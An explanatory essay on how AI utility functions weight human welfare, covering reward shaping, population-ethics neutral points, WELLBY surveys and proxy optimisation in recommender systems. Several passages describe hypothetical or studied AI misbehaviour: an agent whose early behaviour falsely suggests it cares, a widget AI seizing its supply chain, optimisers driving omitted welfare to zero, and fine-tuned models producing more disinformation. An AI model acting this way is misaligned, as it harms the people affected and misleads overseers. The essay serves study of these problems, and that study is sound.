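de Blanc's solution is to translate. A function φ takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then gives each new state the utility of its translation, which in symbols is U(φ(state)). To choose φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes the two models predict each other's behaviour as closely as possible.

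He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends and the positions beside them to their counterparts, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

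The method can make the paperclip maximiser indifferent between outcomes that its original goal did not rank. If φ maps both "1,000 paperclips and a healthy town" and "1,000 paperclips and a sick town" to the old state "1,000 paperclips", both get a utility of 1,000. The agent now has a zero coefficient on people's health, which comes from the translation and not from its original goal.

A different translation could have changed the result. Suppose sick workers leave the machines idle, so the sick town behaves partly like the old state "1,000 paperclips" and partly like an old state with broken machines and 400 paperclips. If φ split the sick town evenly between them, the town's utility would be 700. The agent would then prefer the healthy town even with the number of paperclips held at 1,000, so it would accidentally value people's health for its own sake. De Blanc presents his method as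 ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. A positive weight on welfare doesn't protect against such a crisis either, because the new ontology might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to a person.

### Mention and dependence

A variable can appear in a formula without affecting its value. In U = n + w − w, welfare (w) appears twice but cancels out. A variable can also affect the value without appearing in the formula. An AI with the goal "more smiles" has a utility function that counts only smiles, but the number of smiles depends on what happens to people. If people smile more when their lives improve, the AI has a reason to improve their lives. If facial surgery would produce more smiles, it has a reason to operate on them. It may be indifferent to their welfare when the number of smiles is held constant, but unlike the paperclip maximiser, it cannot achieve its goal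 without affecting people.

Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, provides a less obvious case of mention without dependence. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + gr₁ + g²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

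Programmers sometimes add extra rewards to help the agent learn faster. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind, called potential-based reward shaping, never changes which policies are best, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The programmer chooses a potential P, which can be any function of the state. When the agent moves from a state with potential P₀ to one with potential P₁, it receives an extra reward of gP₁ − P₀, where g is the discount factor.

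Let P be human welfare. The reward now contains a term for welfare at every step, and the discounted sum of these terms is

(gP₁ − P₀) + g(gP₂ − P₁) + g²(gP₃ − P₂) + …

The gP₁ in the first bracket cancels the −gP₁ from the second, and later potentials cancel in the same way. After N steps, only gᴺP_N − P₀ remains. If welfare stays within fixed limits, gᴺP_N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the total approaches −P₀. Since no policy can affect welfare at the start, every policy loses the same amount. When the starting state is random, that amount is the average starting potential, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) prove again in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

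The table applies this to a factory that can dump or filter its waste forever. Welfare starts at 10, and g is 0.9. Dumping reduces welfare to 2 after the first step, and filtering leaves it at 10.

| Policy | Paperclips per step | Extra reward, first step | Extra reward, each later step | Discounted sum of extra rewards | Discounted sum of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump | 6 | −8.2 | −0.2 | −10 | 60 |
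| Filter | 5 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 50 |

Dumping loses the agent a lot of reward in the first step, but less at each later step than filtering would. Dumping therefore still earns 10 more overall. If the programmer had instead added the resulting level of welfare to the reward at each step, the agent would have chosen filtering, which would have been worth 15 per step compared with 8 for dumping.

The cancellation is complete only if the process never ends or the final potential is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward of 100, but with shaping it prefers the other end state whenever g is above 10/99.

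If the factory closes after two steps, for instance, the leftover term is 0.81 times the final level of welfare. Dumping is then worth 11.4 in paperclips alone and 3.02 with shaping, while filtering is worth 9.5 and 7.6. The agent now filters, because the same formula gives people's final welfare a weight of 0.81. Setting the last potential to zero removes this weight, and the agent dumps again. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step normally subtracts the potential added in the step before, but no step follows the final one to subtract its potential.

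Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can affect an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using an ideal potential. It converged quickly when all the initial estimates were 0, but not within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1. So an agent trained with welfare as its potential might avoid dumping at first, when its estimates mostly reflect the immediate penalty of 8.2, and start dumping once it has learned the long-run totals. Someone who watched only its early behaviour could wrongly conclude that it gave people some weight.

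### Which rewards are equivalent

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes: potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. More changes are possible if only the best policies have to stay the same.

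This resembles the rule that a utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues make the connection exact for preferences over lotteries between whole histories. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies each history's total reward by that number, and shaping adds a constant to the total if the potential is the same in every starting state.

Redistribution can also include welfare in a reward without giving it any influence, but whether it does depends on the environment. Suppose one action raises or lowers welfare by 4 with equal chances, and no other action affects welfare. A reward term equal to the change in welfare then averages zero for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the chance of the bad result rises to 90 percent, the term averages −3.2 for that action, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Skalse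 and colleagues prove that if an action's possible results have different probabilities in a second environment, rewards related by redistribution in the first can differ by any amount for that action in the second. Potential shaping doesn't depend on the environment in this way, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent even if the environment changes.

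### What stays constant when welfare changes

Changing the variables in a utility function can make a zero coefficient nonzero, although rescaling the function can't. Suppose each unit of resources makes either one paperclip or one unit of human welfare. Let x be the amount that goes into paperclips and w the amount that goes to people, so the total is s = x + w. The paperclip maximiser has U = x, so its coefficient on w is zero. Since x = s − w, we can also write U = s − w, where the coefficient on w is minus one.

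| Outcome | x | w | s | U = x | U = s − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The two formulas give the same utility for each outcome, so the agent's preferences have not changed. Welfare is 10 units higher in B and in C than in A. In B the extra welfare comes from additional resources, so the number of paperclips and the utility stay the same. In C it comes from resources taken away from paperclips, and utility falls by 10. The coefficient of zero describes the move from A to B, and minus one describes the move from A to C.

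We can even make the coefficient on welfare positive. If we define d = x − w, then U = d + w, and the coefficient is one. If we hold d constant, paperclips and welfare rise together, as they might if healthier people made better workers. The coefficient on welfare therefore depends on which other variables we hold constant.

The same is true of the statement that the agent is indifferent between outcomes that differ *only* in human welfare. People's welfare depends on their food, homes and bodies, so nobody can change it without changing something else. "Only" has to mean that certain other things stay the same, in this case the number of paperclips. On that reading, the agent is neutral, and the minus one does not make it malicious. A malicious agent might have U = x − w, which equals s − 2w. The next table shows how three events would change each agent's utility.

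| Event | Change in U for the neutral agent | Change in U for the malicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| People receive 10 units from outside | 0 | −10 |
| 10 units move from paperclips to people | −10 | −20 |
| A fire destroys 10 units that people were using | 0 | +10 |

The malicious agent would give up almost ten paperclips to start the fire, while the neutral agent would give up none. But their preferences are the same when total resources are fixed and every unit goes either to paperclips or to people. If s is always 100, the neutral agent's utility is 100 − w and the malicious agent's is 100 − 2w. Each is a positive affine transformation of the other, so the agents rank all options and lotteries in the same order, and their top choice is the option that leaves people with nothing. To tell them apart, we would have to offer them a choice that changes the total, such as whether to let the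 gift from outside through.

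## A total utilitarian and lives at the zero level of welfare

A total utilitarian thinks that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives. An agent with this view could have the utility function

U = (w₁ − n) + (w₂ − n) + … + (w_N − n)

where N is the number of people who ever live, w₁ to w_N are the welfare levels of their whole lives, and n is the level of a neutral life. Each person's welfare has a coefficient of 1. A life at level n nevertheless adds zero to the total, so the agent is indifferent to whether it ever begins.

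The paperclip maximiser is indifferent to this too, because nobody's welfare affects its utility. The table compares the two agents when n is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the number of paperclips stays the same.

| Event | Change in U for the total utilitarian | Change in U for the paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| An existing person's welfare rises from 5 to 8 | +3 | 0 |
| An existing person's welfare falls from 5 to 2 | −3 | 0 |
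| A new person lives at 8 | +3 | 0 |
| A new person lives at 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A new person lives at 2 | −3 | 0 |

We could not tell the total utilitarian from the paperclip maximiser by watching them decide whether to create people at level 5. But once such a person exists, the total utilitarian would make sacrifices to improve her life, while the paperclip maximiser would not give up a single paperclip to do so.

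### When the position of the zero matters

The total utilitarian's utility equals the sum of everyone's welfare minus N × n. The N × n term cancels out of a comparison between two outcomes when they contain the same number of people, but not when the numbers differ. The next table gives the agent's utility for three outcomes under three neutral levels.

| Outcome | n = 0 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
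| Ten people at 5 | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Five people at 4 and five at 7 | 55 | 5 | −5 |
| Nobody ever lives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome with five people at 4 and five at 7 beats the one with ten people at 5 by the same margin in every column. The empty world, however, ranks last when n = 0 and first when n = 6. With n = 0, the agent would accept a loss of up to 50 units of welfare among other people so that ten people at 5 could exist. With n = 6, it would accept a loss of up to 10 units to prevent their existence. It would do so out of concern for them, because it takes a life at 5 to be bad for the person who lives it.

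In the empty world, the ten people never live. Killing them would be different, because they would still have lived. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls everyone who exists at some time in history the timeless population, which still includes Julius Caesar. Human extinction would cut short the lives of people alive at the time and also keep later generations out of the timeless population. If those generations would have contained a billion people at 5, their absence lowers the agent's utility by 5 billion units when n is 0, but raises it by 1 billion when n is 6.

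Adding 100 to the agent's utility raises every entry in the table by 100, including those for the empty world, so it changes no choices. Suppose we instead add 1 to each person's welfare and leave n at 5. The total for the ten people at 5 rises from 0 to 10, while the empty world stays at 0 because it has nobody to receive the extra unit. The agent was indifferent between the two and now prefers that the people exist. Lowering n to 4 would have the same effect. Shifting the welfare scale changes no choices only if n shifts by the same amount. For example, if we relabel the scale to run from −5 to 5, the ten people and the neutral level both move from 5 to 0, and the total is still 0.

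Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that the total view is well defined only relative to a zero point, which philosophers usually place where life becomes worth living. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) show in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* that comparing populations of different sizes takes more information about welfare than comparing populations of the same size. An average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by welfare per person, needs less information, because raising the zero level n by 1 lowers every population's average by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the empty world has no average, so this agent needs a further rule to compare it with the others.

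A total requires a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero, as length does. Celsius is only an interval scale because its zero is arbitrary. Nebel points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that if two systems are each at 2°C, there is no sense in which the sum of their temperatures is 4°C. The 4 is the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water. The total utilitarian's formula is also a sum of differences, in this case from n, and it measures total welfare only if a life at n really has zero welfare, not if n is just a level we chose to call zero.

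We know what it means to add lengths because we can lay rods end to end. Something has zero length if joining it to a rod never makes the rod longer. Nebel looks for a comparable way to combine lives, such as imagining that someone leads them one after another. He finds that every candidate depends on controversial claims about what is good for people, and he remains undecided about whether total welfare exists.

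### What makes a life neutral

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a good life as better than nothing and a bad one as worse than nothing. In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) asks what "nothing" could refer to here. If someone says that vinegar on her chips is better than nothing, she is comparing it with plain chips. If a dying man decides that his last weeks would be worse than nothing, he is comparing his whole life with the same life minus those weeks. But a whole life has no earlier part to serve as the baseline.

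One answer is that "nothing" means never existing, so a neutral life is exactly as good for the person as never having lived. Brown objects that a person who never exists has no life to compare with the one she might have had. He also describes a woman with a wretched life who resents her parents for conceiving her. It seems possible to think that her life is bad without thinking that her creation harmed her, but under this definition the two claims are equivalent.

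Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends comparing a person's existence with her nonexistence. On his account, one state is better for a person than another if we ought to prefer it for her sake. We can sensibly wish, for someone's sake, that she had never been born, even though she would then have had no level of welfare. Some philosophers worry that if existing is better for someone, then not existing would have been worse for her, which is absurd because there would have been no "her". Rabinowicz replies that this does not follow, because the relation "better for her" holds only if she exists.

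Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, avoid comparisons with non-existence. They define a neutral life as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences, and set its level at zero by convention. Brown's example of a life without experiences is a permanent coma. But some people think it is bad to spend one's life in a coma, even without pain. If they are right, this definition sets zero at the level of a bad life.

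We could also define a neutral life as one in which the good and the bad balance, but comparing amounts of pleasure and pain may not tell us when they do. Suppose a unit of pain is twice as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of 12 − 16 = −4, and one with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of 1 − 4 = −3. The first life has more pleasure than pain but is worse than the second, so if the second is bad, the first is too. Saying that 8 units of pain outweigh 12 of pleasure because a life with those amounts is bad overall would assume we already know which lives are bad.

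Broome suggests defining a neutral life in terms of time, as Bykvist explains in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (2007). A person's life is neutral at a given moment if continuing it would be as good for her as stopping. A whole life is neutral if it is as good as one that is neutral at every moment. This definition compares only longer lives with shorter ones, so it fails if the value of a life is the average quality of its moments. A life that is wonderful throughout would then have the same value however long it lasted, which makes it neutral by this definition. A life that is dreadful throughout would be neutral for the same reason, but the two cannot both be at zero. Brown proves that every definition based on how a life's value changes over time fails for some theories of welfare.

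None of these difficulties rules out a definition for everyone. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure minus pain, equally weighted, can accept several of the definitions at once. But as Nebel notes, it is not obvious that all the definitions pick out the same level, and the table for ten people shows how much a one-point difference can matter.

### Why an agent that cares can have only one neutral level

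Many people feel that creating a person is neutral over a wide range of welfare levels. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and finds it attractive, but argues that we have to give it up.

He argues by comparing three worlds. World A contains four people. World B contains the same four people, with the same welfare as in A, and a fifth person whose welfare is 8. World C is the same as B except that the fifth person's welfare is 6. Suppose adding her at either level is neutral, meaning the new world is exactly as good as A. Then B and C are equally good. But B is better than C for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else.

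The same reasoning applies to any agent with a utility function. If it is indifferent to adding a person at welfare level 8 and to adding her at level 6, it must be indifferent to whether she lives at 8 or at 6. The paperclip maximiser meets this condition because it is indifferent to adding people at any level. If the rest of the population stays the same, an agent that always prefers a person to be better off can be indifferent to adding her at one level at most.

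Rabinowicz tries to save the intuition by interpreting neutrality differently. He suggests that a world with an extra person in the neutral range is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them.

Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because adding a neutral life can cancel a loss to someone else. Suppose Adam's welfare is 3 and Eve's is 4. A change lowers Eve's to 3 and adds Cain at 3, which is within the neutral range. Eve's loss is bad and Cain's existence is neutral, so together they should make the world worse. But on the view Rabinowicz defends, the new world need not be worse.

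### Setting the threshold above a neutral life

The critical level is the welfare level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. For a total utilitarian, it is the level of a neutral life. Critical-level views allow it to be higher. If a neutral life has welfare zero, these views rank outcomes by the sum of (w_i − c), where w_i is person i's welfare and c is the critical level. A life with welfare between 0 and c is then good for the person who lives it, but adding it makes the world worse.

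The main motive is to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. For example, a thousand people at welfare 80 have a total of 80,000, and a million people at 0.1 have 100,000, so the total utilitarian prefers the million. With c = 2, the thousand people contribute 78,000 and the million contribute −1.9 million, so the ranking reverses.

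A milder version of the problem remains, because a million people at 2.1 contribute 100,000, which is still more than the thousand at 80 contribute. Critical-level views also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. With c = 2, adding ten people at −10 changes the total by −120, while adding 200 people at 1 changes it by −200.

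According to Greaves, a huge population with poor lives can still be better than a smaller one with excellent lives if the critical level is low, but a high critical level makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse, because the lives the agent wants to avoid adding may be quite good. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) therefore calls a sufficiently high critical level a "double-edged sword".

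Blackorby and colleagues show why an agent with c = 2 would not want to kill someone whose welfare is between 0 and 2. Suppose one person's lifetime welfare is 4 and another's is 1, so the total is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If ending the second person's life early would reduce her lifetime welfare to 0, the total would fall to 0, so the agent prefers that she live on. If she had never existed, the total would have been 2, so the agent would rather not have created her, but it gives her welfare full weight once she exists.

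Broome offers other reasons for a positive critical level. He thinks a life at the zero level may be as bad as a life spent in a coma, and that it would probably be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that such a life could be full of worthwhile activity, with the effort exactly balancing the enjoyment at every moment. Broome also thinks it is better for one person to live through four periods at level 1 than for two people to live through two periods each at that level. The formula gives 4 − c for the single long life and 4 − 2c for the two short ones together, so the long life has the higher value when c is positive.

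Broome illustrates this with a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another baby. Most people would save the child, but Bykvist attributes this to the harm the child would otherwise suffer and to parents' special duties. He recommends setting the critical level at the level of a neutral life and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion as the lesser evil.

### Survey estimates of the neutral point

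Charities and governments that compare saving lives with improving them need a value for n, the neutral point. Many measure benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point gain for one person for one year on a 0-to-10 well-being scale. Suppose one programme raises the well-being of 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, and another extends the lives of 100 people at 6 by a year. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, calculate that the first produces 200 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point is. The second produces 600 if the neutral point is 0, but only 100 if it is 5.

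*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates for the Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to improve well-being. The table lists them with each survey's question, and the last column applies each estimate to the ten people at 5.

| Estimate of n | What the survey asked | Respondents | Total for ten people at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
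| 0.56 | At what point life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 44.4 |
| 1.26 | When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 37.4 |
| 2.00 | How they would trade length of life against quality | 75, UK | 30.0 |
| 2.39 | How they compare policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 26.1 |
| 2.49 | At what level they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 25.1 |
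| 2.54 | How they compare policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 24.6 |
| 5.30 | Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | −3.0 |
| 6.05 | What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | −10.5 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. The weighted figure mostly reflects the two questions with 1,800 respondents, which supply about 88 percent of the answers. Four of the estimates come from surveys whose scales mixed several ideas of well-being, such as pain and unhappiness.

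The wording of the question probably explains much of the spread. Samuelsson and colleagues distinguish the zero point, where someone is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, from the neutral point, where existing is worth as much to a person as not existing. In their pilot survey, the average answers were 5.3 for the zero point and 1.3 for the neutral point. Respondents apparently thought that a rather dissatisfied life could still be worth living.

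Most of the questions are also about staying alive. Broome distinguishes the level at which a life is worth continuing, the subject of his chapter *A Life Worth Living* (2004), from the level at which it is worth starting. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the two levels are the same and that an answer about one stage of life applies to the whole life.

Dupret and Plant explain the problems with setting the neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad, at either 5 or 0. Setting it at 5, the seemingly natural midpoint of the scale, implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the many people around the world who rate their satisfaction below 5. Setting it at 0 avoids this, but then no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. A number in between avoids both problems but has no clear theoretical justification.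 The choice also has a large effect on estimates of value. Saving someone who would live another 30 years at 7 is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

The right neutral point may depend on what the scale measures. If welfare consists of happiness, 5 on a happiness scale could mark the point where someone is neither happy nor unhappy overall, and a life at that level would be neutral. If welfare consists of satisfaction with one's life, Dupret and Plant think it may be up to each person to decide where life stops being worth continuing. A survey of the public is therefore better suited to locating the neutral point for satisfaction than for happiness. The two neutral points may be compatible, since people who choose 2 on the satisfaction scale may expect someone at that level to be neither happy nor unhappy.

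## A recommendation system that leaves community well-being out of its objective

A recommendation system decides which videos or posts a user sees. The engineers who build it cannot write down everything they care about. They can easily count clicks, but they have no good measure of how a platform affects its community. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes optimising these systems for long-term well-being as an open challenge, and notes that platforms that look beyond clicks mostly measure whether users keep coming back. The system therefore gets a proxy objective, which covers only part of what its engineers care about. This objective omits well-being just as the paperclip maximiser's omits people, even though the engineers may care about well-being a great deal.

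In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system optimising a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values, and we may care about one of those. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase in its path. They wrote that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so the agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

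Neither remark explains why indifference to something should push it to an extreme, or to which extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains both with a mathematical model, using a recommendation system as an example.

### Four attributes and one budget

The designers in the example care about ad revenue (a), the quality of engagement (e), the diversity of content (d) and community well-being (w). Human utility is the sum, U = a + e + d + w. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by requiring that

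a² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the 100 than the last. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

The proxy objective is a + e. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the platform starts with a chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. The table shows four states on the system's path as it raises the proxy, each using the whole budget.

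| a | e | d | w | Proxy a + e | Human utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes people better off, and human utility reaches the highest level the budget allows at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, human utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy and removes 2 units of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that human utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

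### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

Their Theorem 1 covers any number of attributes. Let s be a state of the world, s_i the value of attribute i in that state, and b_i the lowest value that attribute can take. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more of the budget. In the example, C(s) = a² + e² + d² + w² − 100. The proxy is also continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. Under these conditions, if the optimiser settles on a state s*, every attribute k that the proxy omits is at its minimum there, so s*_k = b_k.

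To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute k is still above its minimum at s*.

1. Lower s_k by a small amount ε that keeps it above b_k. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on s_k.
2. Since C is strictly increasing, it is now below zero, which means that some of the budget is free.
3. Since C is continuous, the optimiser can raise an included attribute j by some small amount δ and still have C ≤ 0.
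4. The new state s' has s'_k = s*_k − ε and s'_j = s*_j + δ. It is feasible and has a higher proxy value than s*, so the optimiser would not have settled on s*.

In the table, lowering well-being from 1 to 0 at (7, 7, 1, 1) frees one unit of the budget, enough to raise ad revenue from 7 to 7.07. The system gains only from the freed unit, not from low well-being itself. It sets well-being to the low extreme because high well-being would use more of the budget.

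The cause is therefore a shared constraint, a limit on resources under which more of one thing leaves less for another. If the example allowed negative well-being, the system would stop at 0, because going lower would use more of the budget. A well-being of −3, for instance, would use (−3)² = 9 units. The sum of squares is increasing only for values above zero, so the theorem does not apply below that.

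*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same argument in a model of economic growth. An AI maximises the consumption of one good. People also need a second good, such as fresh water, which uses resources but is not in the AI's objective, so the AI reduces it to its minimum, typically zero. If the first good cannot yet be produced without the second, people are safe until someone discovers a technology that makes this possible.

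Some writers have questioned how widely Russell's remark applies. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that wants to make exactly 15 widgets, with utility −(v − 15)², where v is the number made. Its expected utility equals minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. The AI can therefore gain by making the variance unusually small, for example by taking over its supply chain and removing anyone who might interfere, even though ordinary production that leaves everything else alone might seem enough.

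*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty may well make an agent careful, but only about its own objective. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that the theorem still holds if we replace each attribute's value with its expected value. An uncertain recommendation system would have reason to avoid risks to ad revenue, but it would avoid risks to the community only where they also threatened revenue or engagement.

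### How much people can lose

Theorem 1 does not imply that people end up worse off than they started. In the example, human utility falls from 16 to 14.1, but it would have risen from 4 to 14.1 if the platform had started at (1, 1, 1, 1).

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and human utility of at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, any change taken far enough must either break the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or lead to low human utility. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every u and every omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings human utility down to u or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

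Neth's example shows the effect of the minimum. People care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), with U = x + y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and its left side increases with x and y even when they are negative. U is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. The table shows the outcome for an optimiser that counts only happiness.

| Minimum of y | Final x | Final U |
|---|---|---|
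| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When beauty can fall to −10 instead of −2, the optimiser sacrifices another 8 units of it for about 0.02 units of happiness.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. If the minimum of y is 0 and people start at (2, 2), optimisation raises their utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds. The condition also fails whenever the utility function has a lower limit, yet a proxy can still harm people in those cases.

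He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest human utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then cannot reach any of those states. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than they are now.

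These conditions also depend less on the scale of human utility than compactness does. A positive affine transformation preserves compactness, but other transformations may not. Actual Balance still holds under any transformation that keeps the ranking of states, and Minimal Balance still holds under any that keeps the same states at the top. We therefore don't need to choose a zero or a unit for human utility to say that a proxy would make people worse off than they are today.

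The recommendation system satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). If it starts there, it also satisfies Actual Balance, since the best state without any well-being, (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), has a utility of only 17.3. If it starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), Actual Balance fails because 17.3 is more than the starting utility of 16. People still lose from that starting point because the system removes diversity and well-being together. So although Actual Balance guarantees a loss, it is not necessary for one.

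### When well-being costs the system nothing

Suppose that community well-being has its own budget, perhaps because it depends mostly on what users do offline. The limits become a² + e² + d² ≤ 51 and w² ≤ 49, which allow the same starting state (1, 1, 7, 7). Lowering well-being no longer makes room to raise revenue or engagement, so the second step of the proof fails. C is not strictly increasing in every attribute, as the proof assumed.

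The system now ends with a and e at 5.05 each and diversity at zero, because diversity still shares their budget. Well-being can be anywhere from 0 to 7 without affecting the proxy. Human utility is therefore between 10.1 and 17.1, depending on how the system breaks ties and what else happens to the community.

Well-being can also help the system. Suppose contented users have more attention to give, so each unit of well-being adds 6 units to the original budget:

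a² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100 + 6w

The system now sets w at 3, because raising well-being further would use more of the budget than it adds. People would prefer w to be 8.22. Well-being thus has instrumental value for this system only up to 3, and the system would reduce any well-being above that level.

Evidence from real systems is mixed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than showing everyone the same list of bestsellers did, although some gained more than others. A system that gives people more of what they choose can benefit them even if its objective doesn't include their welfare.

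El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to accuracy when it is not part of the training objective. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write social media posts about news articles. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of posts and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning posts and the audience's comments.

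After training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, and the share with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's posts won 52.4 percent of the time, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. El and Zou also trained the models to write sales pitches and election messages, and used a second training method. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts.

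These results show that improving a proxy does not always reduce what the proxy omits. Llama may already have exaggerated so much that exaggerating more would not have won over the audience. The audience was simulated and the training was brief, so the results do not show what much stronger optimisation would do.

### Fixing the omitted attributes or correcting the proxy

In the simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, the system must keep every omitted attribute at its current value. Any change that raises the proxy then also raises human utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes as people do. For example, if the platform starts at (1, 1, 6, 6), the system can move to (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), which raises human utility from 14 to 19.5.

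From (1, 1, 7, 7), however, the system can do nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. Human utility stays at 16, even though 20 is possible. The remedy prevents good trades as well as harmful ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

A second remedy lets people check the system at regular intervals and either replace its proxy or turn it off. Without further assumptions, the best they can guarantee is to avoid any loss by turning it off immediately. If they leave it on, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, which never destroys anything without gaining from it. It never moves to a state if another feasible state has at least as high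 a proxy value and keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting value, with at least one closer.
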